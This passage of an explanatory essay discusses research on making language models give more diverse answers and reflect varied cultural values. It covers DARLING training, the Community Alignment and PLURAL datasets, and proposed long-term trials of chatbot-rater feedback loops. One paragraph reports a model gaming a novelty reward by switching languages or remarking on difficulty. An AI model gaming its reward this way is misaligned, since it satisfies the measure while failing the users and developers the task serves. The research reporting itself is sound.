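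Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, on 10,000 requests from WildChat. On a test that counts how many different answers a model gives to the same request, it averaged 5.28 before this training, 2.08 after training on quality alone, and 5.49 after DARLING. It also wrote better answers according to an AI judge, beating a reference model 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after training on quality alone. A larger Llama model, asked four times for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, had said Amazon every time. After DARLING it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. (It also explained each choice at length, though the user had asked it not to.)

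Training on checkable answers can still narrow a model's output. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with automatic checking, the share of competition problems it solved on a single try rose from 14 to 23 percent. The share it solved at least once in 128 tries rose only from 50 to 53 percent, which suggests it had become more reliable at problems it could already solve. Training with DARLING raised the two figures to 27 and 61 percent.

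The results depend on what the classifier counts as different. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding unusual four-word sequences, but in mathematics the model often earned that reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. DARLING also won fewer comparisons than quality-only training on a set of hard requests (31 percent against 34 percent), although this difference could be chance.

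DARLING therefore acts on the first link by widening the range of answers a model puts into circulation, but only among answers that the reward model already scores highly. If most raters dislike religious advice, an answer that draws on faith will get a low quality score, and multiplying that score by 1 will leave it low. Li and colleagues also did not test whether models from different companies would become less alike.

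### Asking people in more than one country

To change which answers a reward model scores highly, developers need different ratings. Recruiting a wider range of raters isn't enough, because people can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the ratings won't show this disagreement.

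Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that the researchers picked to express different values on the Inglehart–Welzel scales. Opinions varied widely within every country, while 21 models answering in English stayed almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, where 41 percent of people scored. The survey probably exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because each person's position is based on about 14 choices across two scales, and with so few choices, people's scores would vary even if they all had the same values.

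The remedy was to ask a model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values". These sets included a reply with traditional values 60 percent of the time, compared with only 15 percent when the researchers sampled four replies separately. They then had an AI judge choose replies according to a given value and trained models on its choices. Fine-tuning barely moved a model towards that value when the replies were sampled separately, even from 21 different models. When the judge chose from the varied sets instead, the tuned model beat the original in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

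Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators see a request and four replies, three written together so that they differ and one written in the ordinary way. They pick the best, often explain why, and continue the conversation for at least one more turn. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, and the dataset records who made which choice, so a developer can distinguish a group whose members are each undecided from one whose members firmly disagree. Pay of $28 to $90 an hour makes this expensive. The method also doesn't make the raters independent of chatbots, which they may have used for years.

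*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper way to cover more countries. It uses AI models to turn 2,000 people's answers to a values survey, collected in 20 countries, into about 500,000 examples of a request with a preferred and a rejected reply. Training on one country's examples brought a model closer to that country's cultural profile, with errors up to 27.7 percent smaller than those of the comparison methods. But the conversion lost some information about where people came from. A program could correctly guess which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time using the survey answers, but 78 percent using the AI-written examples.

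Agarwal and colleagues don't emphasise an advantage of the survey's timing. Its latest round ran from 2017 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, so people's answers can serve as reference data for values even though models wrote the examples, but that timing also means the answers will become outdated.

Someone has to decide which differences count in all such datasets. *PALMs* (2026) describes training a separate model on each of Community Alignment's five countries, which treats the nation as the relevant group. A gay teenager in a conservative country might want protection from that country's average preferences. Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Challenges in Generative AI*, warn in a discussion of homophobia that adapting AI too closely to local values can conflict with universal human rights. Zhang and colleagues say they don't advocate releasing models trained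 solely for any one of the values they tested. But a developer who declines to follow some preferences has to choose which ones, and so far companies make most of these choices.

### Tests that only developers can run

Nobody knows how much any of these measures would weaken the loop, because nobody has measured the whole loop. Thejaswi and colleagues call for controlled studies that follow writers over time, with some using a fixed model, some a model that keeps learning from everyone, and some a personalised one. Researchers could also use the same three groups to test whether people's opinions and ratings change.

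University researchers could run a small version, but small effects would be hard to detect. In the earlier estimate, where one rater in ten had just talked to a chatbot, the share of raters choosing the chatbot's word rose from 50 to 51.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group. It would need more if participants talked to one another, because a phrase or opinion could then spread from one group to the other. Researchers could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but they would need many towns.

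A company with a billion users could run this trial, and only a developer can train a successor model on each group's ratings to see whether the difference carries over. The trial would raise ethical concerns, because some people would spend months using a chatbot that the researchers suspect narrows users' views. Participants should at least give their consent, although people who know what a study is about may behave differently.

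OpenAI already tests updates on a small number of users. A company could keep a similarly small group on an older model for a year and ask about their opinions as well as count their clicks. The company would decide which opinions to ask about and whether to publish the answers, unless outside researchers or a regulator had a say.
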